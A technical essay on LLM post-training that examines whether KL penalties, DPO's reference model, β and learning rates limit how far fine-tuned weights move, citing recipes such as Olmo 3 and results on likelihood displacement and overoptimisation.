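Proposition 3.1 treats an update as fitting the model to a target distribution, which is a reference distribution tilted towards high rewards, as in the formula for π*. The new weights minimise the KL divergence from the target to the model. If the update is small enough, the KL divergence between the new and old models is at most about as large as that between the target and the old model, so a target close to the old model changes the outputs only slightly.

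Proposition 3.2 turns the change in outputs into a distance between weights. Suppose that one update produces a KL divergence of at most K and that the curvature F is at least μ in every direction in which the update moves the weights, with μ greater than 0. Then, for small K,

‖Δθ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ),

apart from a correction that vanishes as K shrinks.

These results assume that the log-probabilities are smooth functions of the weights, that the update fits the target completely, and that the target is close enough for the small-step approximation to hold. The last assumption is doubtful at realistic values of β. With β = 0.05 and a pass-or-fail reward, the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 485 million, which is far too large a change for the approximation on a problem that the model sometimes gets wrong. In practice, an update takes only one or a few gradient steps towards such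 a target, so the learning rate affects the size of the step more than β does.

The value of μ matters even more. If an update has a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats and μ is 1, the weights can move at most 0.02. If μ is one millionth, they can move up to 20. Zhu and colleagues don't estimate μ for any model. They think measuring curvature directly takes too much computation for models that write long chains of reasoning, so they use the principal weights as a stand-in. Without a value for μ, we can't use the bound to work out how small a real update should be.

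This bound is also in some tension with the rest of their theory. They argue that a pretrained model's structure steers updates into directions of low curvature. In those directions μ is small, so the bound allows the largest movements. They may be right about the direction of the updates, but low curvature alone is no reason to expect the updates to be small.

### Large weight changes with identical outputs

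F is exactly 0 in some directions. An attention head multiplies its inputs by a value matrix, mixes the results across tokens and then multiplies them by part of an output matrix. If we reverse the sign of every weight in both matrices, along with any bias added to the values, the two minus signs cancel and the head's output does not change. Each matrix now has a cosine similarity of −1 with its original version and differs from it by twice the original's norm. The KL divergence is 0 for every prompt, so no value of β would penalise the change.

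In their rotation experiment, Zhu and colleagues used the general form of this trick, multiplying the value and output matrices by matching rotations that cancel. Because these rotations can be arbitrarily small, a transformer has continuous paths along which its weights change but its outputs don't. Proposition 3.2 avoids this problem by requiring positive curvature only in the directions that the update uses, but someone still has to show that real updates stay out of flat directions.

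In ordinary training, the weights probably don't move far along exact symmetries. The reward doesn't change in these directions, so the gradient has no component along them. Adam's rescaling can turn the step partly towards them, but moving far along them doesn't improve the objective. If the weights stay put in these directions, it is because there is no gradient to move them, not because of the KL penalty.

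Weight changes that barely affect KL on the training prompts but raise it on other prompts are a more practical concern, because training estimates KL only from answers to the training prompts. A weight that matters mostly for French poetry may have almost no effect on answers to questions about Python, so a run on Python questions could move it a long way without raising the measured KL much.

### From one update to a whole run

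Zhu and colleagues' bound limits the weight change in a single update, not the distance from the SFT model at the end of training. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, each of which would produce a KL divergence of one millionth of a nat on its own. KL grows with the square of the distance between the weights. If the updates go in unrelated directions, the weights move about 32 times as far as in one update, and the total KL is about 0.001 nats. If the updates all go in the same direction, the weights move 1,000 times as far as in one update, and the total KL is about 1 nat.

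The KL penalty in the RLHF objective applies to the whole run because the reference model stays fixed. But it limits KL only to the reward gain divided by β, which is 20 nats for a one-point gain at β = 0.05. The Fisher relation is accurate only when KL is close to 0, so it can't turn a limit of 20 nats into a reliable limit on the weights.

Zhu and colleagues rely on ratio clipping for training without the penalty. PPO and its relatives use clipping to limit how much an update can change the probability of each sampled token. If every probability ratio stays within 1 ± ε, the KL divergence for that update is at most the average answer length times −log(1 − ε). With ε = 0.2 and answers of 1,000 tokens, the limit is 223 nats. They argue that the KL divergence shrinks with ε² when steps are small, which is a much tighter limit, but both limits cover only one update at a time.

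Zhu and colleagues measured KL divergence per token during a run of DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses clipping but no KL penalty, and found that it rose steadily throughout training. They take the gradual rise as evidence of an implicit constraint, but it is equally a sign that limiting each update doesn't stop a model from moving further away over many updates. Lambert shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B, also without a KL penalty (β = 0), in which KL rose and then fluctuated over about a million sampled answers. He considers this curve healthy. Both runs used verifiable rewards.

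### Training with and without the penalty

In theory, the penalty could still limit weight changes in practice. The most direct evidence comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, who trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with and without the KL penalty. They found that 69.8% of the weights stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

Removing the penalty raised the share of changed weights from 30.2% to 31.2%. This very small increase might be real, since two DPO runs in the same paper that differed only in their random seed had identical sparsity to one decimal place. But if the penalty were the main reason most weights don't change, removing it should have made a far bigger difference.

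Mukherjee and colleagues draw the same conclusion about gradient clipping, but the evidence for it is weaker. They say the experiment compared training with and without both kinds of regularisation, yet they report figures only for the KL penalty.

The result is also a limited test of the penalty, because it covers one model and the paper doesn't state the value of β, the length of the runs or the reward. If β was tiny, removing the penalty would have changed little even if a stronger penalty would have had a large effect. Without knowing the reward, we also can't count the result as evidence about preference training.

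A larger problem is that the experiment measures sparsity, not distance. If removing the penalty had made every changed weight move twice as far, the count of changed weights would have been the same. A better test would train one SFT model on preferences with several values of β, including 0, and report the norm of Δθ for each.

Published preference-trained models offer some indirect evidence. SimPO has no reference model and therefore no KL term, but it doesn't seem to change more weights than methods that have one. Mukherjee and colleagues counted unchanged weights in two runs that started from the Llama 3 8B SFT model, and SimPO left slightly more unchanged than KTO, which did use a reference model. This shows that an update can be very sparse without a reference model. It doesn't show that dropping the reference model makes updates sparser, because the two methods also have different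 losses and may have used different learning rates.

In a similar example from RLVR, Zhu and colleagues used DAPO, which has no KL penalty, so that the penalty wouldn't obscure how the weights change. Their run on Qwen3-8B-Base still left about 80% of the weights unchanged, as did another group's GRPO run from the same base model. A penalty for moving away from the reference model therefore can't explain why so many stored weights stayed the same in the DAPO run.

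### Which recipes still use the penalty

Most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026, according to *Regularization*, a chapter of Lambert's book. The penalty's coefficient is usually small and fixed.

A verifiable reward is much harder to exploit than a reward model, and many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty to speed up learning. DAPO did this in 2025. Lambert reports that the 2026 recipe for Zhipu AI's GLM-5 also removes the penalty for the same reason, and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), which trains agents to perform tasks in a computer terminal, describes its objective as clipped PPO with zero KL.

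Lambert also reports on TMax, a recipe for terminal agents that he helped develop. In tests, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe dropped the penalty (β = 0). Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used this recipe in *Tmax* to train models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, usually for 500 steps. Their 9B model solved 33% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of terminal tasks.

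Setting β to exactly 0 is different from making it very small. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then depends only on the expected reward, not on the original model. It therefore no longer favours the solution closest to that model. Suppose a model gives four answers equally often, and two of them are correct. With a tiny positive β, the optimum splits its probability equally between the two correct answers, at a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. With β = 0, a model that always gives the same correct answer is just as good, although its KL divergence is 1.39 nats.

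Recipes without the penalty often still restrict how the model changes, but relative to a model other than the starting one. TMax uses an algorithm called DPPO, which ignores a token in the update if the model in training and the copy that generated the answer assign it probabilities that are too far apart. According to Lambert, this gap causes more trouble in long agent runs than distance from the starting model does. In TMax, training became less stable when the agent took more than 10 turns, but runs with fewer than 5 did not have this problem. The copy that generates the answers receives new weights during training, so staying close to it doesn't keep the model close to where it started.

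## Does DPO hold a model near its reference?

The DPO loss has no KL term that grows as the model moves away from its reference. It uses the reference model only to compare two answers, and this comparison affects the size of the gradient from each pair. If every pair has a clear winner, the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so the model keeps drifting until training ends.

### From the optimum to the loss

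Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss in three steps. The first, already worked through in the previous section, solves the RLHF optimum for the reward:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model. The second step gets rid of it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z and it cancels in the subtraction. The probability becomes σ(βh), where

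h = log[π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)].

The last step replaces π* with π, the model in training, and adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

L = −average of log σ(βh).

The gap h shows how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. It starts at 0 for every pair. The gradient for one pair is

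∇L = −β · σ(−βh) · [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)].

The bracketed term sets the gradient's direction, so a step against the gradient pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor σ(−βh) is the probability of the wrong choice implied by the model's gap h. It starts at 0.5, falls towards 0 as the gap grows, and rises towards 1 if the gap turns negative. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The remaining factor, β, scales the whole gradient.

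In DPO's gradient, the reference model appears only in the factor σ(−βh), which is always positive. It can therefore change the size of a pair's gradient but not reverse its direction. By contrast, a KL penalty pulls the model towards the reference more strongly the further it moves away, and this pull can outweigh the reward.

### What β does

The model predicts a recorded choice with probability p when the gap h satisfies βh = log[p/(1 − p)]. For p = 90%, βh is log 9, or about 2.2, so at β = 0.1 the gap has to reach about 22 nats.

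| β | Gap for a 90% prediction (nats) | Gap for a 99% prediction (nats) | σ(−βh) at a gap of 22 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 220 | 460 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 92 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 46 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | under 0.000001 |

A gap of 22 nats multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 3.5 billion, but in long answers it requires only small changes per token. If both answers have 300 tokens, training can produce this gap by making each token of the preferred answer 3.7% more likely and each token of the rejected answer 3.6% less likely.

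With Adam, β acts mainly by setting the gap at which the loss flattens. β also multiplies the gradient, so cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 makes every gradient at the start of training ten times smaller. Plain gradient descent would then take a first step ten times smaller, but Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, which cancels the factor of ten almost completely. The two runs therefore begin with nearly identical steps and separate only as the gap grows. At a gap of 22 nats, σ(−βh) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.10 in the run with β = 0.1, but only to 0.45 in the run with β = 0.01.

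Adam can also cancel part of the flattening if all the gradients shrink together over a long run, but it cancels less in a short one. With the usual settings, Adam's running estimate of gradient size covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, about twice the length of a 477-step epoch on UltraFeedback. The larger gradients from early in the run therefore still count in the estimate, so the steps get smaller as the gradients shrink.

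### A loss with no finite minimum

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) raises the main objection to the idea that β keeps a DPO-trained model close to its reference. If people always prefer one answer to another, every increase in h lowers the loss, which approaches 0 only as h goes to infinity. At the optimum, the model therefore never gives the rejected answer, whatever the value of β.

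People rarely all prefer the same answer, but a preference dataset can make it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer one answer and the dataset records a single person's choice, the recorded preference is 100% for whichever answer that person chose. Even with three people judging each pair, all three would pick the more popular answer 51% of the time. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, also find that the log-odds that minimise the loss are infinite when a preference is certain. They exclude this case by assumption before analysing how well DPO can fit a set of preferences.

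Conflicting labels can give the loss a finite minimum. If 90 of 100 people choose the same answer, the loss is lowest when the model predicts that choice with 90% probability, which at β = 0.1 means a gap of 22 nats. A cycle, where A is labeled better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, limits the gaps even more. Wills and colleagues explain that the three gaps must sum to 0, because each is a difference between two scores. The loss is then lowest when all three gaps are 0, which leaves the odds among these answers the same as in the reference model. However, a typical dataset seldom repeats an answer across pairs, and a model with billions of weights can probably fit most of the pairs at once, so conflicts may do little to limit the drift.

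Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested their argument on a toy problem with three answers and one label per pair, where the labels formed a consistent ranking. They trained the answers' scores directly, using Adam for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. At every β they tried, DPO produced a policy that always gave the top answer. The 477-step epoch on UltraFeedback is less than 3% as long, and its learning rate is far lower. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues list early stopping as a way to limit this kind of overfitting, and stopping after a single epoch may have much the same effect.

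RLHF has the same problem in principle, because a reward model trained on pairs where one response is always preferred should also learn infinite reward differences. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and its rewards stay finite. The KL penalty can then still keep the model near its reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

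### IPO and the replies to it

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the DPO loss for each pair with

(h − 1/(2β))².

The IPO loss has a target gap, which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. If the gap exceeds the target, the gradient changes sign and shrinks it. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and people always prefer the first. The IPO optimum gives the first answer 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1, while the DPO optimum gives it 100% of the time at both values.

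IPO's fixed target can leave the reference model's mistakes uncorrected. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds the same margin to whatever ranking the reference model has. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 8 nats and the margin is 5 nats, a model with zero loss still favours the rejected answer by 3 nats.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes a more basic objection, which also applies to DPO. The loss controls the ratio between the two answers in a pair, but it doesn't keep either answer's probability near its reference value. For example, suppose the reference model gives A and B 45% each and C 10%, and the dataset compares only A with B. These two trained models have the same gap of about 5 nats, so neither loss can tell them apart:

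| Model | A | B | C | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89.4% | 0.6% | 10% | 0.59 |
| Second | 14.9% | 0.1% | 85% | 1.65 |

The second model has moved most of its probability to an answer nobody judged. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix. They prove that IPO has a unique optimum if the data cover every answer the reference model can give, which no dataset could do for a language model. They also show that there can be infinitely many optima without that coverage.

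### KL in training runs

In the 2023 DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to choose the preferred text in each pair. They varied β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the KL target from 3 to 12 nats for PPO, and measured reward and KL every 100 steps. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL, even compared with PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. But the comparison pooled measurements from different points in training, so we can't tell from it whether β or the length of the run set the distance from the reference.

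Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later measured the drift more directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and compared DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

In these runs, β clearly affected the KL at the end of the epoch, so it restrains drift over a run of fixed length. But KL kept rising during the epoch, and at the same β the 1B model reached much higher values than the larger models, so β didn't fix the distance. As KL increased, summary quality first improved and then declined. The 6.9B models with the loosest constraints did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse, even though they hadn't seen any pair twice.

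IPO ended at lower KL than DPO for the same β, and at 6.9B it showed little or no decline in quality. This supports the objection of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, but the SLiC results complicate it. The SLiC loss for a pair is max(0, 1 − βh), so the pair's gradient is zero once its gap h reaches 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. If DPO's quality declined mainly because its loss has no such stopping point, SLiC should have done better, but it performed much like DPO. One possible reason is that a pair's gap can keep growing after its own gradient reaches zero, because updates from other pairs change the same weights.

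### Falling probability of preferred answers

DPO can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers while making both less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the average log-probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". They produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes", so this case was harmless. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

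The same thing happened in a more realistic test. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the effect to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations, so that making one less likely also makes the other less likely. Removing those pairs prevented the fall in refusals. IPO produced similar displacement in the one-token tests, as we would expect, since its loss also depends only on the gap.

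Another part of the explanation is how a model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. The gradient lowers that answer's score and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely answer's score rises most. After a step of size 1 on the scores, the probabilities are about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. If the second answer was the preferred one, training has made it less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland with identifying this "squeezing effect" and attributes it to negative updates that make errors grow quickly along directions of high curvature. Along these directions, a small change in the weights can change the outputs a lot, so falling probabilities don't imply that the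 weights have moved far.

The fall in the preferred answers' probability may take time to appear. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on four prompts and ten possible answers. The preferred answers first became more likely, then less likely as training continued and probability moved to answers outside the dataset. The paper attributes this to the gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. However, the DPO gradient gives equal weight to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and converting scores to probabilities cancels much of this growth. The toy experiment is therefore better evidence of a delayed fall than the derivation is.

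A moderate fall in the probability of preferred answers isn't necessarily a problem. In their work on overoptimisation, Rafailov and colleagues note that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first. If those answers then resemble samples from the reference model, the average of log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] is approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π). This negative KL starts at 0 and can't be positive, so any movement away from the reference tends to lower the average. In their experiments, summaries improved as the average began to fall and got worse once it had fallen too far.

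### When do DPO and RLHF have the same optimum?

DPO could still inherit RLHF's restraint if the two methods had the same optimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that they do so only if the reference model doesn't favour the rejected answer too strongly. Let δ_ref be the reference model's log-probability for the preferred answer minus that for the rejected one. Their condition is

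δ_ref > −[r(y_w) − r(y_l)]/β

for every pair. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is −10 nats. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 12 nats, the RLHF optimum still favours it by 2, because the reward isn't worth the extra KL. Yang and colleagues say that DPO then pursues a different objective.

The condition correctly identifies when the RLHF optimum ranks a pair the way people do, but it doesn't seem to determine whether the two methods agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better answer in this example 73% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when the gap matches that rate, at 10 nats, which also leaves the model favouring the rejected answer by 2 nats. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two optima coincide whenever the Bradley-Terry loss for the reward has a minimum, however the reference model ranks the pair. The optima differ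 when labels are certain and that minimum doesn't exist.

Yang and colleagues point out that a pair's gradient shrinks as the gap h grows, even if the model still ranks the pair incorrectly. At β = 0.1, correcting an error of 12 nats reduces the gradient's weight, σ(−βh), to 0.23, which is still substantial. Correcting an error of 100 nats would reduce it to 0.00005, so the model would probably keep ranking the pair incorrectly. DPO therefore preserves some of the reference model's strongest preferences, including mistaken ones, even without a KL penalty.

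Wills and colleagues define a measure of success that fits this behaviour. It measures how often training moved the odds towards the preferred answer, compared with the reference model. A model can score perfectly and still assign a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the preferred one in many pairs.

### SimPO, a loss without a reference model

SimPO, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes it possible to see what happens when the reference term is absent. Its loss for a pair is

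−log σ[(β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ],

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a target margin. Dividing by length stops the loss from favouring short answers merely because they have fewer tokens to predict. The formula contains nothing about the SFT model, and it has no finite minimum when every pair has a clear winner. The only link to the SFT model is that training starts there.

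Mukherjee and colleagues found that SimPO models, which are trained without a reference term, kept about as many weights unchanged as the Tülu DPO models did. Differences in data and training settings could hide a modest effect of the reference term, but most stored weights can evidently stay the same without it.

In DPO, the reference model mostly affects how much weight each pair gets in training. If an SFT model favours the rejected answer by 30 nats in one pair and the preferred answer by 30 nats in another, DPO at β = 0.1 starts with a weight of 0.5 on both, because neither gap has changed yet. Without the reference term in the loss, the weights would be 0.95 and 0.05, so training would concentrate on the pair the model gets wrong. Each pair's gradient would still point in the same direction, and under Adam the first steps would be of similar size.

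## What learning rates and run lengths do open projects use, and why not larger ones?

If neither the KL penalty nor DPO's reference model keeps the weights close to their starting values, the simplest remaining explanation is that developers take small steps and stop early. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO the most common learning rates in post-training. Adam's steps scale with the learning rate, so a typical DPO step is about 40 times smaller than an SFT step.

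SFT already uses learning rates one to two orders of magnitude below those of pretraining, according to Lambert. For example, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 had a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. Lambert attributes the lower rate to SFT's smaller dataset, smaller batches and a starting model that already works well. These reasons also apply to preference alignment, but they don't explain why its rate should be another 40 times lower.

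### Recipes compared

The table below compares learning rates for SFT and alignment in several open recipes. The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues. The next three come from *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the Allen Institute's next model family, except for the range of SFT rates, which comes from Lambert. The rates after those come from *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, for which Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. The remaining rows come from *More RLHF, More Trust?*, for which Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models on Anthropic's preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness.

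| Model | Loss | β | SFT rate | Alignment rate | SFT rate ÷ alignment rate | Alignment data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, common rates | DPO | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40 | UltraFeedback, batches of 128 |
| Llama 3 8B, lower SFT rate | DPO | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | the same |
| Mistral 7B, lower SFT rate | DPO | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | the same |
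| Olmo 3 7B Think | length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5–8 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 625–1,000 | 150,000 pairs, 1 epoch |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5–8 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 710–1,140 | 200,000 pairs, 1 epoch |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5–8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 50–80 | 260,000 pairs, 1 epoch |
| GPT-2 124M | DPO | 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 65–325 pairs, 8 epochs |
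| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | about 100,000 pairs, 3 epochs |
| Pythia 1.4B | PPO | 0.05 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 | 3 epochs |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.25 | about 100,000 pairs, 3 epochs |
| Pythia 2.8B | PPO | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 | 3 epochs |
| Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B | DPO | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | about 100,000 pairs, 3 epochs |

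The ratio ranges from a quarter to more than a thousand, so a ratio of 40 is common but far from universal.

The number of updates also varies a lot. With batches of 128, the three Olmo 3 datasets would take between 1,200 and 2,000 updates, compared with 477 for UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues list batches of 8 for DPO, which may mean 32 across their four GPUs. Their three epochs therefore took between 9,000 and 38,000 updates. SFT runs are often longer. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), two epochs of SFT took about 30,000 updates with batches of 128, before a single epoch of DPO.

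The Olmo 3 Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, have the highest ratios of SFT to DPO learning rate, partly because their SFT rate is unusually high. Lambert attributes this to sequence packing, which fits several examples into each training sequence. Each batch then holds more useful text, which makes the gradient less noisy and allows a higher rate. Their DPO rate is also about a sixth of the common one. The 7B Instruct model uses the same loss and β as the 7B Think model, but its DPO rate is 12.5 times higher. Perhaps preference training damages long chains of reasoning more easily than ordinary answers, but we can't tell from the rates alone.

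Batch size might account for part of the usual gap between SFT and DPO learning rates. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), DPO batches had 32 pairs and SFT batches had 256 examples. A common rule of thumb scales the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which would lower an SFT rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO. However, Wang and colleagues used batches of 128 throughout, and the common rates they cite still differ by a factor of 40.

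### Equal rates for SFT and DPO

Two of Li and colleagues' models, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B, had the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs in SFT as in DPO, so they come close to a controlled comparison of the two stages. If DPO usually changes the weights less than SFT only because its steps are smaller, the two stages should have changed these models by similar amounts.

I know of no measurement of the weight changes in these models, but Li and colleagues measured the average perplexity of each model's own output, which is lower when the range of likely answers is narrower. For Pythia 6.9B, SFT lowered it from 6.55 to 6.08, and DPO lowered it to 6.02. For Llama 7B, SFT lowered it from 6.38 to 6.10, and DPO lowered it to 5.94. DPO had a smaller effect than SFT by this measure, even with identical settings. One reason may be that SFT had already trained the models on the preferred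 answers, so they had less to learn from DPO.

These results also show that a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, one twenty-fifth of the common DPO rate, can measurably change a model's outputs over three epochs.

### Recipes with much higher rates

Some projects use a much higher learning rate for alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes DPO runs on 8B and 70B Llama models at 2 × 10⁻⁵, the usual rate for SFT. Most of these runs worked at a β of 0.05, though one 70B run broke down, as I describe below.

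*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a still higher rate, 1 × 10⁻⁴, but that rate isn't comparable with the others because it is for LoRA training. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to them, so the learning rate applies only to A and B. With that study's settings, if A's entries are around 0.01, a first step of 10⁻⁴ in B would change the full matrix's entries by only about 10⁻⁵. Feng and Yang also chose a higher rate for LoRA in one of their supervised comparisons, 2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

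### β in different losses

The β column in the table covers several losses, and β plays a different role in each, so comparing values across losses can be misleading. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) sets β to 5 for DPO, 2 for SimPO, and 0.1 for both IPO and ORPO. A larger β means a tighter restraint within ordinary DPO, but these values don't show that the DPO run was the most restrained of the four.

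That DPO recipe follows Olmo 3, whose loss is length-normalised. It divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

L = −log σ[(β/|y_w|) log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − (β/|y_l|) log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))].

If both answers have n tokens, this is the same as ordinary DPO with a coefficient of β/n. A β of 5 therefore matches an ordinary β of 0.1 for 50-token answers and about 0.017, a looser setting, for 300-token answers.

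The difference is large for the long answers that reasoning models write. To predict a recorded choice with 90% probability, length-normalised DPO with β = 5 needs a gap of 0.44 nats per token between the two answers, whatever their length. Ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 needs a total gap of 22 nats, which is 0.0044 nats per token for 5,000-token answers. The Olmo 3 loss therefore flattens only after a much bigger change to each token's probability. In such a recipe, the learning rate and the number of pairs probably limit the change in the model far more than β does.

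In IPO, β sets the target gap; in SimPO, it scales average log-probabilities; and in ORPO, it weights the preference term against an SFT loss on the preferred answer.

### Learning-rate sweeps

The breakthrough DPO models of late 2023, such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, were an early sign that the learning rate matters.

Olmo 3's developers tested these settings more systematically, varying the learning rate and the number of preference pairs while keeping every other setting fixed. Performance improved up to a certain amount of training and then declined, and the best amount depended on the task. The rates in the table and the dataset sizes are therefore compromises between tasks. This is good evidence that, with this loss and this data, a higher learning rate or a longer run would have made the models worse at some of the tasks the developers cared about.

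Feng and Yang found much less sensitivity in a small model. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to recognise whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. Starting from a well-trained SFT model, they ran DPO with learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Accuracy was 89.75% at the lowest rate and 89.61% at the highest, a difference of fewer than 60 questions out of about 40,000. Changing β from 0.1 to 0.5 had even less effect.

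This result may not apply to chat models. The sweep's learning rates span only a factor of four, and even the lowest is ten times the common DPO rate. A later run with the same rate, β and starting model reached 90.05%, so either chance or the number of epochs made more difference than the learning rate did. The SFT model scored 89.87%, higher than every run we can read from the sweep.

The task also makes DPO unusually similar to SFT. It has only two possible answers, and the loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference term:

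L = −log σ[β(log P(correct) − log P(wrong))].

When only two answers are possible, the SFT loss is this formula with β = 1, so the two stages optimise nearly the same thing. That would explain why DPO without SFT reached 89.46%, and Feng and Yang give a similar explanation. In open-ended writing, however, a model can lower the DPO loss while moving probability to answers that nobody judged, so too high a learning rate can do more damage.

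*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* describes a sweep on larger models. For each model, the study varied the DPO learning rate and β together, starting from an SFT model trained at 3 × 10⁻⁵, a rate chosen through an earlier sweep. A higher β makes the loss flatten sooner and might make a higher DPO learning rate safe, which a sweep at one fixed β could miss.

### Lower SFT rates

The SFT rate may be too high as well. Wang and colleagues lowered it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama 3 8B and to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral 7B, then ran preference training without changing its settings. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model to compare the trained model's answers with a baseline model's.

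| Model | Stage | SFT at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | SFT at the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | SFT only | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | then DPO | 14.2% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | then SimPO | 21.3% | 25.0% |
| Mistral 7B | SFT only | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Mistral 7B | then DPO | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral 7B | then SimPO | 22.9% | 24.0% |

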